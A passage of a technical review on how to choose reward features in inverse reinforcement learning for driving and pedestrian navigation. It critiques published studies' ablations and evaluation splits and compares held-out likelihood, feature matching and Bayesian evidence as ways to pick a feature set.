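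Their baseline had five features: distance from the target lane, deviation from the speed of traffic, turning rate, and closeness in time to the cars ahead and to the car behind. They took these from the driving literature, and refer readers to Naumann, Sun and colleagues (2020) for a detailed survey of such features. The larger set added two more, one for the cars ahead and one for the car behind. For a single car, the new feature is the old closeness feature multiplied by a factor that grows with the prediction error $z$:

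$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \phi_{\text{old}} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{c\,z^2}{t^2 v^2}\right)$$

Here $v$ is a speed and $c$ and $t$ are constants. Samavi and colleagues chose the constants based on performance on the training set, so the larger model had two extra constants to tune as well as two extra weights.

If a car is perfectly predictable, $z$ is zero and the two features are identical, so moving weight from one to the other does not change how well the reward fits the data. Samavi and colleagues report that erratic behaviour was rare in their recordings, so most lane changes contain little information about how to divide the weight.

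The researchers fitted the models to 917 lane changes from Interstate 80, US Highway 101 and the German highD data set, and tested them on another 163. The error is the average distance in metres between the planned and human trajectories, given with its standard deviation.

| Recording | Test lane changes | Error, five features | Error, seven features | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-80, light congestion | 23 | 3.21 ± 2.47 | 3.08 ± 2.46 | 4.1% |
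| I-80, medium | 40 | 4.43 ± 2.78 | 4.38 ± 2.83 | 1.1% |
| I-80, heavy | 27 | 3.63 ± 2.21 | 3.54 ± 2.12 | 2.5% |
| US-101, light | 20 | 5.50 ± 2.82 | 4.85 ± 2.13 | 11.8% |
| US-101, medium | 22 | 6.12 ± 4.93 | 5.27 ± 4.06 | 13.9% |
| US-101, heavy | 23 | 3.81 ± 1.56 | 3.51 ± 2.63 | 8.0% |
| highD | 8 | 4.39 ± 2.31 | 4.13 ± 2.25 | 6.1% |

Across all 163 lane changes, the average error fell from about 4.4 metres to 4.1. The US-101 recordings made up 40% of the test lane changes but accounted for about 80% of that reduction. On I-80, the average error fell by only 8 centimetres.

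The paper gives the standard deviation of each model's error, but not of the difference between the two models' errors on the same lane change, which is needed to judge the improvement. The largest gain was 0.85 metres, in medium congestion on US-101. Even if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.9, this gain would be only about 1.8 standard errors above zero.

But the error fell in all seven recordings. If the new features were useless and each recording were an independent coin toss, that would happen once in 128 tries. So the gain in prediction is probably real, though small.

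Samavi and colleagues concede that almost any extra feature might have improved the fit, as long as it wasn't too closely correlated with the existing ones. This is a bigger worry for the training data than for the test data. Researchers could settle the question with a control in which they shuffle the unpredictability scores among the lane changes, refit, and see whether the improvement disappears.

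Shuffling wouldn't rule out another explanation. The baseline measures closeness to the cars ahead as distance divided by the driver's own speed, which ignores whether the gap is closing. A car that brakes suddenly is hard to predict and also closes the gap, so the unpredictability features would improve the predictions even if drivers cared only about closing gaps.

One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. The car ahead unexpectedly sped up and pulled away. The model with the unpredictability features treated the acceleration as a danger and held back, but the human driver didn't. Samavi and colleagues describe such overcautious cases as a minority. Adding relative speed to both feature sets would show how much of the gain remains.

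### Making other cars brake

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhiyu Huang, Jingda Wu and Chen Lv, tested an idea similar to courtesy. Its reward has eight features. Seven cover speed, comfort, collisions and the risk from cars in front and behind. The eighth, the interaction feature, adds up how hard the driver makes other cars brake.

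Huang and colleagues picked 100 drivers on US-101 and fitted a separate reward to each. They also fitted one shared reward to 150 trajectories from 20 drivers. They fixed the collision weight at −10 because doing so gave better predictions than learning it, so each reward had seven free weights.

Their accuracy measure is the distance between the human's actual position after five seconds and the closest of the model's three most probable trajectories at that time. They call this "human likeness", although lower values are better. The table lists it as the error.

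| Reward | Version | Training log-likelihood | Training error (m) | Test error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Full | −2.062 | 1.572 | 2.066 |
| Individual | No interaction feature | −2.145 | 1.708 | 2.199 |
| Individual | Other cars never react | −2.016 | 1.533 | 2.145 |
| Shared | Full | −2.411 | 2.231 | 2.681 |
| Shared | No interaction feature | −2.474 | 2.473 | 3.410 |
| Shared | Other cars never react | −2.381 | 2.161 | 3.174 |

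Removing the interaction feature raised the test error by 6% for the individual rewards and 27% for the shared one. The paper reports no likelihood for the test data.

The split between training and test data makes the individual results hard to interpret. Each driver was on camera for 50 to 70 seconds, from which Huang and colleagues took 50 five-second windows, randomly assigning 35 to training and 15 to testing. The windows total 250 seconds, so they must overlap heavily. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring windows start about a second apart and share about four seconds of footage, and more than nine in ten test windows have an immediate neighbour in the training set.

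The overlap also affects the one-nat rule. The interaction feature improves the training log-likelihood by 0.083 nats per window, or 2.9 nats over 35 windows, which would comfortably justify one more weight. But a minute of driving contains only 12 non-overlapping five-second windows, and over 12 windows the gain is 1.0 nats, right at the threshold. The case for the feature is stronger in the shared reward, where the gain is about 9.5 nats over 150 trajectories.

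Even there, the gain may come partly from how the simulation works. To calculate the features of a trajectory the driver didn't take, the simulator replays the surrounding cars as recorded, changing a car's motion only when something comes too close in front of it. The recording already includes other drivers' reactions to the real trajectory, so that trajectory tends to cause no further braking. The alternatives tend to cause more because the recorded traffic wasn't reacting to them. A driver with no concern for others would therefore still appear to avoid making them brake.

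Huang and colleagues also took the rewards they had already learned and tested them with forecasts of the surrounding traffic instead of recordings. The shared reward's error rose only from 2.681 to 2.722 metres, so its accuracy doesn't depend much on replaying the recorded traffic. The individual rewards' error rose more, from 2.066 to 2.316 metres. The paper doesn't repeat the ablation with forecast traffic, which would have tested the interaction feature directly.

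The version where other cars never react keeps the same list of features but changes the simulation. This improved every training score and worsened every test score, so a designer who looked only at training data would have chosen the wrong simulator. These differences can't be attributed to the simulator alone, because this version also loses the interaction feature. That feature counts only braking by cars that have reacted, so it is always zero when no car reacts.

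The individual rewards did 0.6 metres better than the shared one on the test windows, and Huang and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. Both use the same features, but the 100 individual rewards have 700 free weights in total, while the shared reward has seven. The training and test windows also overlap, which favours the individual rewards, but the results don't show by how much.

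### When a feature stands in for another

The sizes of the errors in these studies can't be compared, because Samavi and colleagues measured the average distance along a single planned trajectory, whereas Huang and colleagues allowed three guesses and measured only the endpoint. The results do agree in direction, but both are hard to interpret, since a feature can improve predictions just by being correlated with something the designer left out.

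Suppose drivers care about a quantity $b$, such as closing speed, which the baseline omits. Researchers add a different feature $c$, which drivers don't care about at all. Assume that across the possible trajectories the totals of $b$ and $c$ are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, and that neither is correlated with the other features. Maximum entropy IRL matches the average of $c$, which the drivers' preference about $b$ has shifted, so with plenty of data it gives $c$ the weight

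$$\hat w_c = w_b\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

Adding the stand-in $c$ raises the log-likelihood by $\rho^2$ times the gain from adding $b$. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 64% of the gain. If $b$ would add 0.5 nats per trajectory, $c$ would add 0.32, or 32 nats over 100 held-out trajectories. This passes any reasonable test for including the feature, and more demonstrations only make the evidence for $c$ look stronger.

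If the reward contained both $b$ and $c$, the weight on $c$ would tend to zero as data accumulated. It would therefore be useful to put rival features into the same reward, which none of these studies did. Courtesy and unpredictability would be good candidates. Sun and colleagues' courteous planner merged more gently and left a larger gap, and Samavi and colleagues' planner delayed its merge and kept further away from erratic cars. Both baselines apparently merged too aggressively, so any feature that made the planner more cautious might have reduced the error.

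Some of the studies also share test data. Samavi and colleagues used lane changes from I-80, as did Sun and colleagues, and recordings from US-101, as did Huang and colleagues. When many groups try features on the same few recordings and mostly publish the ones that help, some of the successes will be luck, even if each group keeps its own test set untouched. We can be more confident in a new feature if it also helps on a road that nobody has yet used to test features. The highD result is a small step in that direction, since it covers only eight test lane changes.

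### Feature sets for crowds

Robots that move among pedestrians need similar features. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014) called for systematic comparisons because researchers typically picked features ad hoc, without evaluating the alternatives. They built software for comparing features and learning algorithms, and tested two IRL approaches with several feature sets in large simulations, using objective and subjective measures of performance. They don't say in the abstract whether the algorithm or the features matter more.

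Varying both is the right design for that question, because a feature set that works well with one algorithm may do badly with another. Later comparisons of algorithms often don't settle it. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020), three of the four algorithms used the same hand-picked features, four for driving alone and six for driving among others. The fourth, guided cost learning, took whole trajectories as input and learned its own features. If it does better or worse than the rest, the algorithm or the features could be responsible.

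Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, proposed a feature for anticipated collisions. It is roughly one over the square of the time left before two people would collide at their current velocities, and close to zero if they would not collide. They argue that people avoid each other by looking ahead, whereas the usual distance features measure only how close people already are.

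The experiment compared two sets of four features. Both included the anticipation feature, a plain distance feature and a penalty for straying from the desired velocity. The fourth feature penalised the square of a person's acceleration in one set and its magnitude in the other. The experiment therefore compares two ways of measuring effort and doesn't test what anticipation adds.

The weights provide some indirect evidence that distance contributed little. After scaling the features to a comparable range, the anticipation weight was about 20 times the distance weight in one model and 7 times in the other. But Gonon and Billard report that the anticipation feature got a negligible weight if they smoothed the recorded tracks too little before fitting, presumably because noise in the tracks then looked like acceleration unrelated to anyone nearby. An analyst who smoothed less might have concluded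 that pedestrians don't look ahead.

The training data were 22 samples from a shopping mall, each 4.8 seconds long with several people in it. There were two test sets, one of 21 other samples from the same mall and one of 99 samples from a university campus. In the mall test, the optimiser started from the real human trajectory and searched for a nearby optimum of the learned reward. This measures whether the real trajectory is close to an optimum, which is a much easier test than predicting the trajectory from its beginning.

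The campus test predicted each walk from its beginning, although the researchers inferred the person's goal from the later half of the recording. Squared acceleration gave smaller errors shortly after the start of a prediction, and magnitude gave smaller errors later on. The tracking data contained two collisions, defined as moments when people came within 40 centimetres of each other. The squared model produced four, the magnitude model none, and a model in which everyone keeps a constant velocity produced 38. Zero and four are equally far from the human count, although having no collisions is desirable in a robot.

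Gonon and Billard then used the magnitude model to steer a robotic wheelchair through a busy corridor. The wheelchair completed four of five runs, and in the fifth a supervisor stopped it before it hit a distracted person who was standing still. They name several causes, including tracking errors and the model's assumption that everyone cooperates. They also conclude that the reward should penalise contact at low relative speed more heavily. At low speed the time to collision is long, so the anticipation feature is weak when two people are close together and moving slowly. If such moments were rare in the data, this weakness would have little effect on a test of average prediction error.

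### Crowd studies in 2025

More recent crowd research has focused on algorithms and network architectures. Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, used only three kinds of feature: distance to the goal, distance to other people and control effort. Their method learns a separate set of weights for each person instead of one set for everybody. As when Huang and colleagues modelled drivers individually, this enlarges the reward class without adding features.

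On the study's own recordings from a campus intersection, the method's average error was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.40 for single-agent maximum entropy IRL and 0.29 for the best two neural predictors. The error was about a third lower than with single-agent IRL, which is less than the more than twofold improvement claimed in the abstract for this data set.

The recordings also contain less evidence than the 500 scenes suggest. Chandra and colleagues kept only 20 pedestrian tracks, five from each direction, and combined them in threes to make the scenes. Most of the people in these scenes presumably never met, so their tracks can't show how they reacted to one another. The paper mentions a 60–40 split between training and test data but doesn't explain how it treats tracks that appear in several scenes. If it divides the scenes at random, practically every track appears in both sets. The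 method also did well on other groups' data, with an average error of 0.23 metres on five standard pedestrian scenes, compared with 0.50 metres for single-agent IRL. Its advantage therefore doesn't rest on the 500 scenes alone, but none of these tests compared one feature set with another.

Other researchers used neural networks to produce the reward. In a thesis on automated driving, Rosbach trained a network to predict a different reward function for each driving situation. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced hand-designed features with a network that produces a map of rewards for a robot meeting a person at a narrow crossing. They had 15 demonstrations, so they generated extra ones from nearby starting points and added a penalty that keeps the reward similar in neighbouring places.

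The main comparisons are with ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance algorithm, and with a robot that follows a fixed rule for giving way. These comparisons test the whole system at once, so they can't show which inputs matter. The network receives eight hand-chosen inputs: three colour channels of an overhead image, the past paths of the robot and the person, the person's heading and speed, and the robot's goal. Removing them one at a time and retraining would be equivalent to a feature ablation, with the same risk that one input stands in for another. For instance, the image shows where the person is standing, but if people behave differently towards someone who is looking at a phone, the network can learn that only from whatever traces it leaves in the person's path and speed.

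## Do matching feature averages on a new task show that the features are right?

Most of the driving and crowd studies measured how many metres separate a predicted trajectory from the real one. This measure heavily penalises a car that drives just like the human but changes lane two seconds later. Comparing feature averages penalises such a car less, because it only tests whether the car drives as fast, as smoothly and as close to others as the demonstrator does on average over many trips. A match on a new task is good evidence that the policy imitates the demonstrator in the respects the features measure, but weak evidence that the features are right, because the comparison excludes anything the feature set leaves out.

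### What a match guarantees

Suppose the true reward is $w\cdot\phi$ with $\lVert w\rVert_2\le 1$, and a policy $\tilde\pi$ has a feature expectation within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. Then

$$|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E| = |w\cdot(\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E)| \le \lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

The first inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one, which implies the condition on length. Under their assumption, the policy also can't lose more than the largest mismatch on any single feature, which is often a tighter limit.

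In one driving style, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policy spent 13.3% of its time in collision, compared with the demonstrator's 11.7%, but only 32% in the middle lane, compared with 47%. The middle-lane gap, 0.147 before rounding, is the largest among the six published features. If the true reward depends only on those six, the policy therefore earns at most 0.147 less reward per time step than the demonstrator.

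The demonstrator's averages are estimates. Abbeel and Ng calculate how many demonstrations are enough to guarantee a given accuracy. With 15 features scaled to average between 0 and 1, about 19,000 demonstrations are enough to get within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Their grid experiments needed far fewer, so comparing each mismatch with its standard error is more useful in practice.

### Why the training tasks don't count

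Maximum entropy IRL makes the model's feature averages match the demonstrator's on the training tasks, whether or not the features are sensible. For example, if the reward's only feature is the number of blue cars overtaken, the model will match the demonstrator's average for that number.

A mismatch on the training tasks therefore usually points to a problem with the fitting, such as an optimiser that stopped early, a penalty on the weights, or a poor approximation of the normaliser. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues describe an example of the last problem in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their group's earlier work on pedestrians estimated the feature averages from only the most probable trajectories. This underestimated the feature values, and the resulting model favoured very unlikely ways of getting round obstacles and other people.

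The same shortcut can spoil a test on a new task. A demonstrator's average includes some clumsy trips, while a planner that always takes the best trajectory has none, so its average jerk may be lower than the demonstrator's even if the features and weights are perfect. To test the model of the demonstrator, the designer should sample trajectories from it. To test the robot that will drive, the designer should use the trajectories the planner chooses and expect their feature averages to differ somewhat from the demonstrator's.

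On a new task, the weights stay fixed, so the averages may not match. In the earlier example, the fit may have put the weight on distance from the person when the demonstrator was actually avoiding the laptop. If so, when the person moves across the room, the arm passes closer to the laptop than the demonstrator would, and its average distance from the laptop no longer matches the demonstrator's. This test needs demonstrations of the new task, unlike a test that only judges how well the robot performs it.

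Comparing feature averages also gives more detail than a likelihood score. In maximum entropy IRL without chance events, the mismatches on held-out demonstrations are the gradient of their log-likelihood with respect to the feature weights, so each mismatch shows whether raising or lowering that feature's weight would predict the demonstrations better.

### A missing feature can improve the match

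Suppose a designer tests two feature sets on a motorway that wasn't used in the fitting. One contains only speed, and the other contains speed and following distance. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Demonstrator | Speed only | Speed and following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 28.0 | 28.0 | 27.4 |
| Average following distance (m) | 45 | 18 | 41 |
| Hard braking per 100 km | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

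The traffic largely determines the speed, so a tailgating car can match the demonstrator's average speed exactly. Suppose the designer measures each mismatch in standard deviations across the demonstrator's trips, say 2 m/s for speed and 10 metres for following distance. If the designer scores each set on its own features, the speed-only set has a mismatch of zero, even though it is the worse set. The larger set is off by 0.3 on speed and 0.4 on following distance, for a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

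If the true reward has weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.8 on following distance in these units, the larger set's policy loses 0.5, which equals the bound. The speed-only policy loses 2.16. The bound for speed alone is zero, but it holds only if the true reward uses no features outside the comparison.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, extend the bound to a learner that lacks some of the features. When the learner sees some of the true features unchanged and none of the others, the result is

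$$|w^*\cdot(\mu_E-\mu(\tilde\pi))| < \epsilon + \rho D$$

Here $\epsilon$ bounds the mismatch on the features the learner sees, and $D$ is the greatest distance between the full feature expectations of any two policies. The quantity $\rho$, called the teaching risk, is the length of the part of the true weight vector that belongs to the missing features. It is 0.8 for the speed-only set. A better match reduces $\epsilon$ but does not change the second term.

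The paper's simplest example is a row of five cells whose rewards rise from negative on the left to positive on the right. The learner's only feature is whether it is in the middle cell, where the reward is zero. The best policy goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image goes to the left-hand end and has the same feature average, but collects negative rewards. The learner's worst case is better if the teacher demonstrates a mediocre policy that alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, because the mirror image of that policy is less bad.

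Haug and colleagues also trained learners with randomly restricted views of a 20 by 20 grid. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but many learners did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the bound is pessimistic. They then let a teacher add features one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the risk most. This worked clearly better than adding random features and almost as well as simulating the learner with each candidate feature. But calculating the risk requires the true weights, which a designer using IRL doesn't have.

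### A fixed list of audit features

A designer can compare every candidate feature set on the same list of measurements, whether or not a given reward uses them. This list of audit features should include some that no candidate uses, such as hard braking in the motorway example, because the candidates may all omit something that matters. It's best to write the list before seeing any results, starting with whatever a passenger or another driver would complain about.

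The designer should put the mismatches on a common scale, such as the demonstrator's standard deviation, and give each a standard error. With 20 independent audit features, about one will be more than two standard errors off by chance. The designer should also check each feature and each type of road separately, because a car that follows too closely in heavy traffic and too far back in light traffic can still have the right average following distance.

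Audit features outside the reward are informative even on the training tasks, since the fit doesn't force them to match. Suppose the average total of such a feature is off by $m$, and $v$ is the part of its variance under the model that the reward's own features don't explain. For a small mismatch, adding the feature would raise the log-likelihood by about

$$\frac{m^2}{2v}$$

nats per training trajectory. With $n$ trajectories, the total gain passes the one-nat threshold when $m$ exceeds about 1.4 times $\sqrt{v/n}$, its standard error. An audit can therefore suggest which feature to try next without a separate fit for each one. It can't show that the demonstrator cares about that feature, which may only be standing in for another.

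Once a feature is in the reward, fitting makes its average match the demonstrations on the training tasks. The feature is then no longer an independent check on those tasks, so the designer needs new audit features to replace it.

Feature averages can also match when the behaviour is different. A driver who always stays 40 metres behind the next car has the same average following distance as one who spends half the time at 70 metres and half at 10. Adding the squared distance to the list, as with polynomial features, would reveal the difference in spread. The share of time spent closer than 20 metres would also reveal it, and is easier to interpret. Kretzschmar and colleagues' pedestrian model uses one over the squared distance, and the average of that quantity is about eight times higher for the second driver.

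Many different distributions of behavior can match even a long list of feature averages. Kretzschmar and colleagues model the choice to pass someone on the left or the right separately from the details of the path, and give that choice its own features for the side of passing and for walking through a group. Checking only average speed and clearance could miss a robot that always passes on the wrong side.

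### Volkswagen's planner

Rosbach, James and colleagues (*Driving with Style*, 2019) used IRL to tune the planner of a prototype Volkswagen. They group earlier work on driving styles by Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) with methods that tune a local planner for a single task. Their planner uses one reward for everything from lane following to emergency stops. The reward has 12 features, seven for the car's motion and the rest for things like lane centres, kerbs and zebra crossings. In each planning cycle, the planner generates about 4,000 candidate trajectories, and the ones closest to the human's route serve as the demonstrations.

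They tracked training with the expected value difference:

$$\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}p(\pi\mid\theta)\,V_\theta(\pi)-\sum_{\pi\in\Pi^D}p(\pi\mid\theta)\,V_\theta(\pi)$$

Here $\Pi$ contains all the candidates, $\Pi^D$ contains the demonstrations, and $V_\theta$ is a trajectory's discounted reward under the learned weights $\theta$. The formula combines the feature mismatches into one number, using the same weights that are being tested. The name might suggest a loss of true reward, but the formula can't measure that because nobody knows a human driver's true reward.

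The difference in learned reward between a policy and the demonstrator is a poor way to compare feature sets. A missing feature contributes nothing to it, weights near zero keep it small whatever the car does, and mismatches in opposite directions can cancel. They cancel for Abbeel and Ng's car-hitting policy, which scores only 0.003 per time step above the demonstrator on the six published features under its learned weights, despite the 15-point gap in middle-lane driving.

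Rosbach and colleagues also measured the distance to the human's route, which isn't a reward feature and so works like an audit feature. During training, they averaged this distance over all candidates, weighted by probability. On separate test roads, they measured it for the planner's best trajectory, in 944 planning cycles on straight roads and 369 on curvy ones. The table shows how much each measure fell.

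| Road | Value difference, training | Distance, training | Test distance, random starting weights | Test distance, expert-tuned starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 63% | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Curvy | 67% | 54% | 43% | 4% |

Both training measures improved more on curvy roads, but the test distance improved much more on straight ones, so the training figures were a poor guide to where the learned rewards helped most. On curvy test roads, the learned rewards were only 4% better than the expert's hand-tuned weights. All the rewards used the same 12 features, and the recordings had no moving traffic to react to, so the experiment can't show whether any features were missing.

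### A language model that edits the features

*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) uses the mismatches to revise the feature set automatically. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives the simulator's code, a description of the task and pictures of a demonstration, and writes a set of features as a Python function. IRL then fits the weights and trains a policy. Next, GPT-4o receives each feature's average for the demonstration and for the learned policy, along with the weights and the episode lengths. The prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or discarding features whose averages differ a lot, and GPT-4o can also add new ones. The process runs for three rounds.

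The paper gives figures for two rounds on a simulated humanoid that has to run as fast as possible. After the first round, GPT-4o multiplied the speed feature by ten, stretched the scales for uprightness and heading, and added a feature for sideways speed. The table shows the averages converted back to the original units, with speed before any scaling.

| | Demonstration | After round 1 | After round 2 |
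|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Uprightness | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Heading | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Episode length (steps) | 1,000 | 691 | 932 |

The gap in speed grew from 0.17 to 0.63 in the units given to GPT-4o, even though the policy had moved closer to the demonstration. A fixed scale avoids this confusion. It also shows that uprightness got worse, from 0.05 too high to about 0.12 too low. After the first round, the clearest sign of a problem was episode length, which isn't a reward feature. Episodes were ending early even though average uprightness and heading were higher than the demonstrator's.

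Rescaling a feature shouldn't matter in ordinary maximum entropy IRL, because the weight can adjust to compensate. It matters here because Chen and colleagues force the absolute values of the weights to sum to one. Before this normalization, they give every weight update the same total size, however small the mismatch, and they make only five updates per round. The fit may therefore overshoot the weights that would match the averages, so a remaining mismatch doesn't necessarily mean a feature is badly written.

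The full method did better than a version without the feedback rounds on all nine simulated robot tasks. For example, it scored 8.49 instead of 5.05 on a four-legged walker and 22.97 instead of 0.02 on a robot hand called AllegroHand. Each score is the best of three runs. However, the full method also gets more attempts, and the experiments don't include a version in which GPT-4o rewrites the features equally often without seeing the averages. They therefore don't show how much the mismatches themselves helped.

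Discarding a mismatched feature is risky for the same reason as using the speed-only reward. If the policy can't match the demonstrator's following distance, deleting that feature removes the mismatch from the next round's feedback, and the car keeps tailgating. Keeping every discarded feature on the audit list would prevent this.

The AllegroHand result also shows that good imitation can be weak evidence that the learned reward is right. A policy trained on the learned reward scored 22.97, close to the 23.70 from a policy trained on the true reward, but the correlation between the two rewards was only 0.58.

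## Does Bayesian evidence choose a better feature set?

Bayesian evidence scores a whole reward class, while held-out likelihood and feature matching each evaluate a single fitted reward. The score is the probability of the demonstrations, averaged over the prior on the reward weights. It needs no held-out data and automatically penalises unnecessary features. But the size of the penalty depends on the designer's prior, and evidence has no clear advantage over held-out likelihood for predicting new behaviour. IRL researchers have rarely used evidence to choose features.

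### Averaging over the weights

A prior $p(w)$ is a probability distribution that describes which weights the designer considers plausible before seeing any data. The evidence for a reward class $M$ is the likelihood of the demonstrations $D$, averaged over that prior:

$$p(D\mid M)=\int p(D\mid w,M)\,p(w\mid M)\,dw$$

Adding a feature can't lower the best likelihood in the class, but it can lower the average.

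Suppose ten drivers each choose between a motorway and a ring road. A model with no features gives each road a probability of one half, so any sequence of ten choices has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A second model has a feature for the motorway's toll, with a prior on its weight that makes every probability of taking the motorway, from 0 to 1, equally plausible. If six drivers take the motorway, the best toll weight fits slightly better than no feature, but the toll model's evidence is only 1 in 2,310. If nine drivers take it, the toll model's evidence is 1 in 110, about nine times that of the model with no features.

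A model's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to one. The toll model gives a lot of probability to lopsided results, which leaves less for even ones. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting preference for the most constrained class that fits the data as a form of Occam's razor.

### The Laplace approximation and BIC

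The integral rarely has an exact solution, but it is easy to approximate when the likelihood has one narrow peak. Take a single feature with curvature $h$ per demonstration, and let $\hat w$ be its best-fitting weight. Near the peak, the likelihood of $n$ demonstrations is roughly

$$p(D\mid w)\approx p(D\mid\hat w)\,\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}nh(w-\hat w)^2\right)$$

If the prior hardly changes across the peak, the integral is the height of the peak, times the prior density there, times the width $\sqrt{2\pi/(nh)}$. For a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, this gives

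$$\ln p(D\mid M)\approx \ln p(D\mid\hat w)-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(nh\sigma^2)-\frac{\hat w^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is the Laplace approximation. Its middle term is the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's, where the posterior is the weight's distribution after seeing the data. The more the data narrow down a weight, the larger the penalty for including its feature.

Dropping the terms that don't grow with $n$ leaves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which has a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$ nats per feature. With 100 demonstrations, the penalty is 2.3 nats, and BIC selects a useless feature about 3% of the time, compared with 16% under Akaike's rule. With 1,000 demonstrations, the penalty is 3.5 nats and the rate falls below 1%.

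Lotfi and colleagues criticise the Laplace approximation for neural networks because the likelihood has many peaks and the approximation measures only one. This objection is weaker for maximum entropy IRL with a weighted sum of features, where the log-likelihood has no separate peaks if the environment is deterministic. The approximation can still fail for a feature such as collisions, because the likelihood has no peak if the demonstrator never collides.

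When the data barely narrow a weight, the prior's curvature also matters, and the middle term becomes $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+nh\sigma^2)$. If the robot arm's distances to the laptop and to the person have variance 1 and correlation 0.98, the data provide little information about how to split the weight between them. With 100 demonstrations and $\sigma=1$, the penalty for adding the second distance is therefore about 0.9 nats, compared with 2.3 under BIC.

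Bayesian evidence gives little basis for choosing between the distance to the laptop and the distance to the person as the reward feature. If only the laptop matters and its distance adds 10 nats to the log-likelihood, using the distance to the person instead adds 9.6, so the evidence favours the laptop by only about three to two.

### The width of the prior

Making the prior ten times wider lowers the log evidence by $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, for each well-determined feature, although it hardly changes the fitted weights. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, showed this with 100 data points scattered around a straight line. They compared a constant, a line and a quadratic under three priors on the coefficients other than the intercept. The table shows the log evidence, where higher is better.

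| Prior variance | Constant | Line (true) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |

The widest prior gives the constant the highest evidence. The prior in the bottom row is 100 times wider than the one in the middle row, which should lower the log evidence by 4.6 nats per coefficient. The log evidence falls by 4.55 nats for the line and 9.13 for the quadratic.

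The same thing can happen with a driving reward. In the earlier example, ten extra features improved the fit to 1,000 trajectories by 70 nats. BIC's penalty for them is 35 nats, so they are kept. That penalty corresponds to a prior about as wide as the uncertainty left by a single demonstration. With a prior 100 times wider, the penalty would be 81 nats and the features would be rejected, even though both priors lead to nearly the same predictions. The features' units also matter, as they do with an L1 penalty.

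In a workshop talk on Bayesian model choice, Fortuin (2026) said that simplicity "is always defined relative to a prior belief or representational system". Designers sometimes use the prior width that maximises the evidence instead of choosing one themselves. According to *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022), this method doesn't converge to the prior that predicts best, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation does. A designer who uses evidence should at least check whether the winning feature set changes across a reasonable range of prior widths.

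### Why evidence is expensive in IRL

The direct way to estimate the integral is to draw weights from the prior and average their likelihoods. If there are ten features and the posterior is a tenth as wide as the prior in each direction, only about one draw in ten billion lands near the peak. In IRL, each draw also requires solving a planning problem.

Bayesian IRL usually relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the space of weights and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. This wastes fewer draws, but *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the standard algorithm still solves the planning problem for every sample. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) reports results for such a sampler on grids with up to 256 weights, but lists them as unavailable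 for 576 and 1,024.

MCMC doesn't normally produce the evidence either. It uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, in which the evidence cancels, so *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drops the term. Estimating the evidence requires an additional method, such as annealed importance sampling, which moves from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions. For a short list of features, the Laplace approximation takes much less computation because it needs only one fit and an estimate of the curvature.

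### A prior over feature sets

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) treats the feature set as unknown, which avoids computing the evidence for each set separately. Like FIRL, its algorithm builds reward features as conjunctions of simple facts about a state, called atomic features.

The prior on these conjunctions is the Indian buffet process, with atomic features as the customers and conjunctions as the dishes. The first atomic feature joins a random number of conjunctions, with average $\alpha$. The $m$-th joins each existing conjunction with probability $\zeta/m$, where $\zeta$ is the number of atomic features already in it, and then starts an average of $\alpha/m$ new ones. With 31 atomic features, $\alpha=1$ gives about four conjunctions on average, but the number has no fixed upper limit. The prior can also negate an atomic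 feature inside a conjunction or exclude it from all conjunctions.

The likelihood comes from earlier Bayesian IRL work and differs slightly from maximum entropy IRL:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\eta\,Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\eta\,Q^*(s,a'))}$$

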